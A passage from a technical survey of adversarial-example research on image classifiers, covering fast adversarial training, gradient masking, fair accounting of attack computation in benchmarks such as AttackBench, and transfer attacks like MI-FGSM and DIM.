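| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

So training on one-step attacks can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues confirmed this for small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which does not depend on gradients. At ε = 0.1, it verified that 96.8% of the digits were robust with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training. Their claim that FGSM training is "as effective" as PGD training is slightly overstated for CIFAR-10, where PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher but took more than five times as long.

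Robust accuracy can depend heavily on the details of the random start. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks with the random start from Tramèr and colleagues, which moves every pixel by the same distance before a half-size step. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, which is too much variation to draw a conclusion from a single run. When they instead drew starting points from the whole permitted range and took a full-size step, it averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

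Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Without it, every pixel change is −ε, 0 or +ε, and the network may learn to resist only those values. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD on networks that had collapsed, the successful perturbations tended to lie further inside the limit.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes the importance of variety. It argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation on average in L2 distance, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. It also reports that random starts do not prevent the collapse at larger ε.

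*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery instead. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network became robust despite several collapses, while ordinary training with random starts failed after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, since shorter perturbations could make collapses both rarer and easier to recover from.

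Random starts do not fully prevent the collapse. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that they delayed it from about the 20th pass over the training data to the 70th. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several later remedies. Among them, GradAlign trains the network to have similar gradients at the clean picture and the adversarial one, and N-FGSM uses stronger noise and drops the clipping to ε. According to the 2024 paper, the mechanism was still poorly explained.

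A collapse is much easier to detect than to explain. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images after each pass through the data and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the average losses under PGD and FGSM. During FGSM training, the two losses are similar at first, but a large gap opens once the network starts to mask its gradients. The gap stays small throughout PGD training.

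### When one step beats many

In the white-box setting, an iterative attack should do at least as well as FGSM under the same limit, because it can correct its direction at each step. I-FGSM may never reach the image that FGSM produces, so FGSM may do better on a few images. If FGSM does better across a whole test set, something is probably wrong. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the iterative attack is faulty, and suggest plotting its success rate and the model's loss against the number of steps. If the loss does not steadily move in the attacker's favour, a smaller step size may help. Carlini (2018) gives gradient masking by the model as another possible cause in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page that the longer 2019 paper replaced.

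(The warning applies only when the attacker has the victim's gradients. On unseen models, one step can beat many even if nothing is broken.)

Passing this check does not rule out masking, since masking can defeat both FGSM and PGD. Croce and Hein describe a simple case in which the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very confident model can have a gradient of exactly zero at almost every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so neither attack moves those pixels. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction, and on one CIFAR-10 defence this was enough to make PGD work again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

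Carlini and colleagues recommend several further checks:

- Double the number of steps. If success rises, the attack had not finished. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence required a million.
- Try an attack that uses no gradients. It should almost always do worse than a gradient-based one, both on average and on individual images.
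- Try a transfer attack from a similar model without the defence. If it beats the white-box attack, the defended model's gradients are probably misleading.

### How much weak attacks can overstate robustness

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, measured the effect of omitting such checks. They reproduced the evaluations of several published defences, with small changes to standardise conditions, then attacked the same defences with stronger methods. One of these was SPSA, which nudges all the pixels up or down at random, measures how the model's output changes, and estimates a direction from many such trials. Because the nudges have a definite size, SPSA can work where the exact gradient is useless or does not exist.

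| Defence | Images and ε | Original type of attack | Accuracy (%) | Stronger attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8 | Transferred FGSM | 75 | SPSA | 10 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer | 75 | PGD through the denoiser and classifier | 0 |
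| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | Transfer from a fixed set of versions | 36 | Gradient descent averaged over the randomness | 1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8 | PGD | 47 | SPSA | 51 |

Only the PixelDefend result was directly due to FGSM, which was the strongest of the original attacks there. The denoiser had won a competition against more than a hundred attacks designed without knowledge of it, but it failed completely once the attacker computed gradients through the whole system. An attack can therefore be weak because of where its gradients come from as well as how many it uses.

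The adversarially trained network is the exception. SPSA did worse than PGD against it, and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of the images. This is some evidence that the network's gradients were informative, though Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive.

Carlini's 2018 page gives a practical rule for comparing defences. If defence A looks better under FGSM and defence B looks better under PGD, then B is the stronger defence. An attacker can use PGD, so doing better under FGSM does not make A safer.

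### FGSM as the lowest reference for a new attack

These warnings apply to evaluating models, and FGSM can still serve as a baseline for new attacks. A new white-box attack that uses more gradients than FGSM and still can't beat it is no improvement.

Beating FGSM proves much less. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues on an ordinary Inception v3, adding a random start to the one-step attack raised the error rate by 10.4 points without any extra gradient evaluations. Taking two gradient steps instead of one raised it by 16.7 points. If a new ten-step attack beat FGSM by 15 points on this model, a second step could therefore explain the whole gain.

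On the model with masked gradients, the random start made a difference of 38.2 points. A paper that compared its attack only with FGSM on that model could attribute those 38 points to an elaborate new component when random noise would have done the same. A convincing white-box comparison therefore needs FGSM as the weakest baseline and a properly tuned PGD or APGD as a stronger one, run with the same loss and the same number of gradient evaluations as the new attack.

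## Counting computation and scoring attacks on one scale

Most papers measure an attack's computation in iterations, but an iteration of one attack can take far more computation than an iteration of another. Some papers also score attacks by their success rate at one ε, while others use the typical size of the perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a benchmark that counts every pass through the model and scores white-box attacks on a single scale. On that scale, repeating FGSM in small steps closes about nine-tenths of the gap between FGSM and the best attack.

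### What ten iterations can cost

Suppose a paper compares a new attack with I-FGSM and gives each ten iterations. I-FGSM makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, then one more forward pass to check whether the final image fools the model. The new attack computes the gradients of two class scores separately, so each iteration takes one forward pass and two backward passes. It also runs from five random starting points for each of four values of a weighting constant and keeps the best result.

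| | I-FGSM | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Iterations in all runs | 10 | 200 |
| Forward passes | 10 | 200 |
| Backward passes | 10 | 400 |
| Final checks | 1 | 20 |
| Total passes | 21 | 620 |

The new attack uses about 30 times as much computation as ten-step I-FGSM. With the same 620 passes, I-FGSM could take 309 steps, or take its ten steps from 29 random starting points.

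The case is invented, but real attack code has the same features. By default, most implementations of Carlini and Wagner's attack take 10,000 steps, split across several runs to find a good weighting constant. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations of that attack and of another, FAB, that compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the scores first would give the same result with one backward pass instead of two.

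### Fixed limits and smallest changes

Attacks also differ in what they are trying to do. A fixed-limit attack solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A smallest-change attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f misclassifying x + δ

FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and APGD work within a fixed limit ε on perturbation size, while FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Scoring both kinds by average perturbation size would be unfair to FGSM, which moves nearly every pixel by the full ε even when a tenth of that would have been enough.

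In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues give both smallest-change and fixed-limit attacks a success rate at each ε and a smallest successful perturbation for each image. To score a smallest-change attack at a given ε, they count any perturbation larger than ε as a failure. To find the smallest successful perturbation for a fixed-limit attack, they rerun it at different values of ε, using binary search to find the smallest value that works on each image.

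The table scores white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 by both the median L-infinity distance, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy that remains at ε = 8/255. DeepFool is a smallest-change attack that moves the input toward a nearby decision boundary.

| Attack | Ordinary model: median distance | Ordinary model: accuracy (%) | PGD-trained model: median distance | PGD-trained model: accuracy (%) |
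|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.005 | 21.6 | 0.039 | 56.0 |
| I-FGSM | 0.002 | 0.0 | 0.030 | 48.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.003 | 0.0 | 0.032 | 50.9 |
| DeepFool | 0.003 | 0.0 | 0.040 | 56.5 |

On the ordinary model, three attacks tie at zero accuracy because the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) is more than ten times the perturbation that a typical image needs. I-FGSM still does best by median distance. On the PGD-trained model, I-FGSM's median is just below 0.031 and its remaining accuracy is just below 50%. These two results are consistent because the median is the limit at which the attack succeeds on half the images. DeepFool is much better than FGSM on the ordinary model but very slightly worse on the trained one, so a researcher who tested only the trained model might conclude that DeepFool's added complexity has no benefit.

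### How one epsilon can reverse a ranking

Take a model that classifies four test images correctly, and two attacks, A and B. The smallest perturbations with which they succeed, in units of 1/255, are 1, 2, 12 and 12 for A and 3, 4, 5 and 10 for B. Their curves of robust accuracy against ε are then:

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under A (%) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
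| Accuracy under B (%) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

At a perturbation limit of ε = 2, attack A fools the model on half the images and attack B on none. At ε = 8, B clearly fools it more often than A. Two research teams could each test at just one of these limits, run everything correctly and publish opposite conclusions.

*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports real curves that cross in this way. It compares I-FGSM with a momentum version on CIFAR-10, measuring perturbations by L2 distance. The momentum attack did better at smaller distances, but I-FGSM overtook it when both were close to 100% success. The curves crossed even though each showed only the best results from many parameter settings.

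Attacks can also be compared by the area under the whole curve, but the ranking can depend on the limit up to which the area is measured. A smaller area means a stronger attack, because accuracy falls sooner. The area up to a given limit equals the average distance over the images, where any distance above the limit is replaced by the limit and images that the model already misclassifies count as zero. Up to ε = 4, the area is 2.75 for A and 3.75 for B, so A is stronger. Up to ε = 10, it is 5.75 for A and 5.5 for B, so B is slightly stronger.

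Comparing attacks by area therefore requires choosing a range of distances, which Wu and colleagues ask researchers to state. Their tool divides the range into intervals, keeps the best result from any parameter setting in each interval, and computes the area under the resulting curve, which plots attack success rather than accuracy. They reason that a real attacker would choose the best settings for each distance. That may be true, but searching for those settings takes computation that the curve leaves out. An attack with one setting that works well at every distance gets no credit for being easier to use.

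Dong and colleagues add a second curve of accuracy against the number of iterations or model queries. It can distinguish two attacks that both reduce accuracy to zero, one in 10 iterations and the other in 100. A fair comparison of computation should plot accuracy against the number of passes instead, for the reasons above.

### The wrapper and the search over epsilon

AttackBench plots the curve over ε for 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attack inventors' own released code. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models, using the full test set of 10,000 images, and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images.

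The benchmark puts each model inside a wrapper that counts forward and backward passes separately for every image. The cap is 2,000 passes in total, or 1,000 steps for an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step. The longer 2024 version of *AttackBench* by Cinà, Rony and colleagues explains that once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but cannot make further progress. This enforces the cap without changing the attack's code.

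The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last image, which may be worse than an earlier one. It stores a cryptographic hash of each image so later researchers can check that they are testing the same images.

Fixed-limit attacks go through a search over ε, which starts at 1/255 for L-infinity attacks. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that works, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image at any ε of at least 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. After these ten runs, the smallest successful ε is within about a hundredth of a brightness level of the threshold.

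Those ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so I-FGSM gets about 100 steps at each ε instead of 1,000. A smallest-change attack doesn't need to search over ε, so it can use all 2,000 passes in one run. This puts fixed-limit attacks at somewhat of a disadvantage, though they still rank highest for L-infinity.

AttackBench's search affects FGSM differently because it can choose the best step length for each image, and a success at a small ε counts at every larger limit. Ordinary FGSM with a fixed ε has neither advantage. The benchmark reports 40 forward and 20 backward passes for FGSM, which would fit 20 trial values of ε with one gradient and one check each, although the 2024 version describes a search of ten steps. Binary search can also miss some of FGSM's successes, because FGSM may work at one ε and fail at a larger one. Dong's 2020 supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* describes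 a line search before the binary search for FGSM, which makes such a miss less likely.

### The optimality score

To get one number per attack, Cinà and colleagues compare its curve with the best result that any attack achieved. For each image they take the smallest successful perturbation found by any of the implementations, and these minimums define an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the smallest limit at which the best attack's curve reaches zero, and ρ the model's accuracy on clean images. The score, which they call local optimality, is

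(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best attack's curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within the range, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that finds the smallest known perturbation for every image scores 1, or 100%. Averaging over the models gives global optimality.

In the four-image example, the best perturbations from A and B together are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so ε₀ is 10. The model starts with 100% accuracy, so ρε₀ is also 10. The area under the best curve is (1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/4 = 4.5. The scores are

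- A: (10 − 5.75)/(10 − 4.5) = 77%
- B: (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 4.5) = 82%

Now somebody submits a third attack, C, which needs perturbations of 7, 7, 7 and 6. It is worse than A or B on most of the images, but on the fourth it lowers the smallest known perturbation from 10 to 6. That makes ε₀ equal to 6, and everyone's score changes:

| Attack | Score before C (%) | Score after C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 90 |
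| B | 82 | 60 |
| C | | 0 |

C reverses the order of A and B even though it scores zero. The example is extreme because a quarter of the test set changed at once. But even in a test set of 10,000 images, ε₀ always depends on a single image, the one whose smallest known perturbation is largest. The best curve should move less when many strong attacks are already included, and attacks whose curves never cross cannot switch order.

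### FGSM, I-FGSM and the best attacks

The L-infinity results on CIFAR-10 quantify how much FGSM loses by taking only one step. Targeted APGD aims for several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. Foolbox, AdvLib and TorchAttacks are attack libraries, and I-FGSM is named "BIM" in Foolbox.

| Attack and implementation | Optimality (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (seconds) |
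|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, TorchAttacks | 62.9 | 40 | 20 | 7.9 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 93.2 | 1,000 | 990 | 281.8 |
| I-FGSM, Foolbox | 94.6 | 999 | 989 | 692.3 |
| APGD, original code | 97.5 | 775 | 755 | 711.5 |
| Targeted APGD, original code | 97.6 | 629 | 584 | 626.1 |

Targeted APGD beats FGSM by 34.7 points, and plain I-FGSM achieves 31.7 of those points, or 91%. Adaptive step sizes, momentum and targeting several classes together add the remaining 3 points. They also save computation, since targeted APGD needs about 40% fewer passes than I-FGSM.

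With no limit on ε, FGSM succeeds on 97.6% of images and I-FGSM on 99.9%, so success rate alone would have hidden nearly all of the difference between the two attacks.

The average also conceals some variation between models:

| CIFAR-10 model | FGSM (%) | I-FGSM (%) | Targeted APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Certified defence | 84.1 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training meant to cover unseen attacks | 62.1 | 98.3 | 96.2 |
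| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 60.3 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 51.8 | 83.5 | 94.7 |

On the third model, I-FGSM beats targeted APGD. It falls well behind only on the last model, where it trails by 11 points and where one would expect a more sophisticated attack to help. On ImageNet, I-FGSM scores 98.0% and the best attack 99.2%, so the added complexity helps even less there.

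A more complex attack can also score lower than a simple one. The L-infinity version of Carlini and Wagner's attack in ART, another library, scored 62.5% after up to 2,314 seconds, slightly less than FGSM scored in 7.9 seconds. Attacks from the same family succeeded on every image in Carlini and Wagner's own targeted experiments. They rely on a long search, though, and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten most versions to fit within 2,000 passes, so the result is better evidence of how the attack performs on a small budget than of what it can do with a large one.

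Cinà and colleagues found that, across all norms, nearly all of the strongest attacks separate the length of the step from the size of the gradient. Taking the gradient's sign, as FGSM does, is about the simplest way to do this. Many of the strongest attacks also shrink their steps during the run, but few use momentum or similar optimisers. These observations are about whole attacks, so they don't show what effect removing a single feature would have.

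Run times are less reliable for comparing attacks than pass counts because they depend heavily on the code. The times in the first table match those on the slowest of the five models for each attack. On one model, TorchAttacks' FGSM took 7.9 seconds and the other four libraries' took about 24 or 25, with identical scores and almost identical pass counts. Foolbox's I-FGSM appears more than twice as slow as AdvLib's PGD, but when Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds. The difference probably comes from how the two libraries handle batches. Only AdvLib lets a fixed-limit attack use a different ε for each image in a batch, which makes the search over ε much more efficient.

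### The same attack in different libraries

Code can affect the score as well as the time, and by far more than the 3 points that separate I-FGSM from targeted APGD.

The simple baseline's score also depends on its implementation. Under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, ART's version of I-FGSM scored 22.6%, while Foolbox's version averaged about 88% over the same five models. The one-step L2 attack scored 37.9%. Someone using ART would therefore have concluded that iteration makes the attack worse, and could have reported beating I-FGSM by a wide margin with an ordinary attack.

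APGD also did badly in ART. On CIFAR-10 under an L1 limit (a cap on the sum of all the pixel changes), it scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up passes at the current ε, so the attack reaches the cap on passes before it can try smaller values. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they made it look much weaker because the benchmark counted their passes toward the cap and the attack could not adjust to it.

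The largest gap in the L-infinity results, between two implementations of APGD on ImageNet, is harder to explain. The original code scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version 97%. Under an L2 limit, the scores were 36.2% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to the loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by rescaling the class scores. That difference is a plausible explanation, given how much the choice of loss mattered in Croce and Hein's own experiments.

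The difference in loss may not fully explain the 58-point gap on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit, the original code scored 97.5% and AdvLib's version averaged about 96%, so the loss would have to matter far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Running the original code with AdvLib's loss would show how much of the gap the loss explains.

Other faults stopped attacks from running. The original code for one attack crashes unless every image is misclassified at the start. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool fails on certain labels when processing images in batches, and one Foolbox attack crashes while bringing its perturbation back within the permitted range.

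Some of the detailed scores also look wrong. In the 2024 version, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on each CIFAR-10 model, so it cannot have attacked anything. The formula should give it a score of zero, but its L-infinity scores run from 56% to 66%, higher than FGSM's on three of the five models. When Cinà and colleagues ran the same library one image at a time, its APGD made about 1,600 passes and scored 98.5%, so batch processing seems to have caused the failure. The main tables leave out the failed runs, but these runs are a reason to trust low scores less than high ones.

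### A cap is not a match

All attacks in AttackBench face the same maximum, but they don't all use it. FGSM makes 60 of its 2,000 permitted passes, or 3%. Its 62.9% is therefore the score of a very cheap attack, and the gap of 34.7 points between it and targeted APGD combines the benefit of a better method with the benefit of about 20 times as much computation. To separate them, someone would have to let the one-step attack spend the rest of its allowance, for instance by trying many random starts at each ε. I-FGSM is a much better match for APGD. It makes 1,988 passes and APGD makes 1,530, so extra computation cannot explain APGD's higher score. (Comparisons of transfer attacks need matched baselines for the same reason.)

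The benchmark also runs nearly every attack on its default settings, which Cinà and colleagues present as a safeguard against misconfiguration. The resulting scores show practitioners how a library's attacks perform without tuning. They are less suitable for judging the idea behind an attack, because programmers choose defaults with a particular budget and norm in mind. APGD's five random starts in ART show how badly a sensible default can fit a new budget. A researcher who tuned a new attack and compared it with these scores would give it an unfair advantage.

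Averaging over models can also hide how an attack performs on each one. Under an L-infinity limit, AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the five CIFAR-10 models. It scored 0.6% on the fifth, which obscures its gradients. FAB eventually found adversarial examples for 99.9% of the images on that model, but the perturbations were too large to count toward the score. Its average of about 78% is far from all five scores, and replacing that one model would move FAB close to the top of the table.

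The area under the curve is also the wrong measure for some purposes. Whether an attack is the strongest at 8/255 depends on the height of the curve at 8/255, and the attack with the best score over the whole range may not be the strongest there.

The scores are relative to the attacks that Cinà and colleagues included, so adding a better attack could lower them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the online leaderboard as continuously updated, but the results it discusses still come from the original 102 implementations. The project's website gives the same coverage. Adding an attack takes little work, because the benchmark stores every earlier result and only has to recompute the scores. Since the scores can change, anyone who quotes one, such as 94.6%, should give the date or version of the ranking.

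## Attacks on unseen models, where more steps can hurt

Repeating FGSM in small steps raised its score by about 32 points on the CIFAR-10 models in AttackBench, where the attacker could compute the gradients of the model under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only the gradients of a surrogate model, and extra steps can make the attack less effective. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one network and tested them on twelve other models. One-step FGSM beat ten-step I-FGSM on all twelve.

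### Fitting the surrogate too closely

Two networks trained for the same task respond to many of the same features, so a change that raises one network's loss often raises the other's. But each network also has peculiarities, and every extra step on the surrogate gives an attack another chance to exploit the surrogate's, which doesn't help against the victim. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2018) compare this to overfitting in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They say I-FGSM ends up in poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss, whereas FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because its linear approximation fails over a large step. FGSM therefore does badly on the surrogate but transfers better.

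The earlier two-pixel model, with margin 1 − 2a − b + 3ab, can serve as the surrogate for a victim with margin 1 − 0.9a − 0.9b. At the original picture, raising either pixel lowers both margins, but only the surrogate has the term 3ab. An attack can change each pixel by at most 1 and succeeds if it makes the margin negative.

| Attack | a | b | Surrogate's margin | Victim's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
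| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, one step of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| I-FGSM, 4 steps of 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| I-FGSM, 8 steps of 0.25 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

FGSM fools only the victim, and I-FGSM fools only the surrogate. From the third step on, I-FGSM lowers b only because the surrogate has a term that the victim lacks. By the eighth step, the surrogate's margin has reached its lowest possible value, and the victim's has returned to its starting value. The example is designed to favor FGSM, and I-FGSM would be the better attack if the victim were more like the surrogate.

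### Momentum

The standard remedy is MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced. It steps along the sign of a running sum of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The sum g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM, since dividing a gradient by its L1 norm doesn't change its signs. With μ = 1, the default in TorchAttacks, every past gradient counts as much as the newest one. Dividing by the norm keeps a single step with a huge gradient from dominating the sum. Momentum needs no extra gradient evaluations, only enough memory to store the sum.

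In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first two gradients push b up and the third pushes it down. The three contributions cancel exactly, so b stays at 0.5 on the third step. After four steps the attack reaches a = 1 and b = 0.25, which fools both models, with a margin of −0.5 on the surrogate and −0.125 on the victim.

Dong and colleagues also ran the attack on several surrogates at once. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, this approach won first place in both the untargeted and targeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

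### One surrogate and twelve victims

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate for most of their tests. They tested the attacks against three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer type of image classifier) and five defences. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and iterative untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255 each.

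Their published averages cover 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself, so an attack's white-box success counts toward what is supposed to be a measure of transfer. The last column below averages their results over the other 12 models.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Published average (%) | Average without ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
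| I-FGS²M | 99.8 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4 | 32.3 | 26.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, two refinements of I-FGSM, beat FGSM in the published average, which includes the surrogate, but do worse than FGSM on unseen models. I-FGS²M is the gradient-weighted attack discussed earlier, and VA-I-FGSM takes larger steps that may temporarily leave the permitted range. A researcher who compared either one only with I-FGSM would have correctly reported a gain of 4 or 5 points but missed that FGSM does better on unseen models.

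MI-FGSM beats FGSM on 11 of the 12 victims. The exception is DiffPure, a defence that cleans the picture with a diffusion model before classifying it, against which FGSM succeeds on 15.8% of pictures and MI-FGSM on 13.3%.

Some complicated attacks do far better than FGSM. MEF looks for perturbations that keep the loss high even when the picture changes a little, on the theory that such perturbations depend less on one network's details. OPS computes gradients under many image transformations and random perturbations, and it succeeds on at least 88% of pictures for 10 of the 12 victims. Leads this large are hard to explain by small differences in set-up.

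### Is FGSM's win over I-FGSM real?

FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, unless clipping reduces the change. I-FGSM, with ten steps of ε/10, moves a pixel that far only if the gradient's sign never changes. If a pixel takes eight steps up and two down, it ends up 0.6ε from its starting value. If the signs were random, the typical change would be about 0.32ε. So the two attacks have the same L-infinity limit, but FGSM makes a larger change in L2 distance, and some of its advantage on unseen models may come from the size of that change rather than a more transferable direction.

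This would be easy to check by pushing every pixel of the finished I-FGSM perturbation to the full ε in the direction it has already moved, then testing it again. If the success rate rises to FGSM's level, overfitting is not needed to explain the difference. Momentum may also help partly by making the perturbation larger, since it makes a pixel less likely to reverse direction. But size can't explain why MI-FGSM or MEF beats FGSM, because FGSM already makes nearly the largest L2 change that the limit allows.

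Wang and colleagues' success rates also include errors that the victims make on clean pictures. On the adversarially trained victim, FGSM scores 40.0%, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. On a defence that adds random noise and takes a vote, the scores are 26.8%, 26.2% and 27.4%. Since such different attacks score almost the same, most of these errors would probably occur without an attack. Without these two victims, the averages are 27.7% for FGSM, 19.4% for I-FGSM and 33.0% for MI-FGSM, so the ranking is the same and FGSM's lead over I-FGSM is slightly larger.

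### Ten iterations are not ten gradients

The benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients computed in each, and many newer attacks average several gradients per iteration. According to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), three of them (the scale-invariant method, Admix and EMI-FGSM) need at least five forward passes per iteration.

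DIM is a fairer baseline for these attacks than I-FGSM with more steps, because I-FGSM already uses ten times as much computation as FGSM and transfers worse. DIM is MI-FGSM with the picture randomly resized and padded before each gradient, so successive steps cannot all fit the same view. It still uses one gradient per iteration, but it averages 45.6% over the 12 victims, 12.5 points higher than MI-FGSM. It also beats the scale-invariant method, which averages 43.5% and uses at least five times as many passes.

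DEM goes further by averaging the gradients from several resized copies. Its average is 65.5%. MEF leads MI-FGSM by 43 points but DEM by only 10. Even the comparison with DEM is matched only if both methods use the same number of gradients, but it gives a much better idea of how much MEF's own techniques might contribute.

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks from different families, because an attacker can combine them. They prefer to compare attacks within a family and test how well the families combine. This is sensible for judging an idea, but an attacker with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between MEF and DEM. A paper can address both concerns by reporting the number of gradients each attack computes, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future work report how much computation attacks use.

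They also found cases in which researchers proposing new attacks seem to have overlooked strong existing ones. VMI-FGSM, an earlier method that corrects each gradient using others from nearby pictures, has a published average of 52.7%. AI-FGTM reaches 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM 39.9%, but neither averages over neighbours, so their lower scores may partly reflect less computation. Admix (56.6%) and PAM (55.8%) both use multiple transformed pictures but score below DEM (68.1%). Wang and colleagues say that several papers on input transformations compared their attacks with gradient-based ones, which are generally weaker.

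### The choice of models can decide the winner

TIM, another addition to MI-FGSM, smooths the gradient to approximate an average over shifted copies of the picture. Its published average is 38.8%, close to MI-FGSM's 38.3%. But TIM averages 37.7% on the five defences, against MI-FGSM's 31.5%, and 31.1% on the seven undefended models, against 34.3%. A paper that tested on only one of these groups could therefore present the smoothing as a clear success or a failure.

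The number of surrogates also matters. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack on four equally weighted convolutional networks together, it averaged 52.2% over the nine models outside that group. MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7% on the same nine. Four surrogates need four gradients per iteration, so this gain also comes partly from extra computation.

Their conclusion about more elaborate ensembles doesn't match their numbers. They write that equal weighting is suboptimal and that four methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients outperform it. On the nine unseen models, three of the four do worse than equal weighting, at 43.2%, 51.4% and 51.7%, and the fourth is ahead by 0.4 points. The published averages, which include the four surrogates, show the same pattern. MBA, which samples many versions of a surrogate network, did help, averaging 63.0%.

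The size of the limit may also favour some attacks. In *BlackboxBench*, an independent benchmark with 30 transfer attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that methods that aim for semantically meaningful perturbations generally need larger limits to perform well. One of these is DRA, which retrains the surrogate and averages 86.4% in Wang and colleagues' tables. Its high rank at 16/255 may not hold at 8/255 or 4/255.

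Even the name "ResNet-50" doesn't fully specify the surrogate, because the software library torchvision has replaced its standard ResNet weights with ones trained on more heavily altered pictures. The newer weights make the network harder to attack, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them. Anyone who copies a baseline's success rate from an older paper may therefore be comparing attacks on two different networks. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving adversarial pictures as ordinary image files before testing them. A step of 1.6 brightness levels, for example, produces fractional pixel values that a PNG file has to round.

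### Targeted attacks that stopped too early

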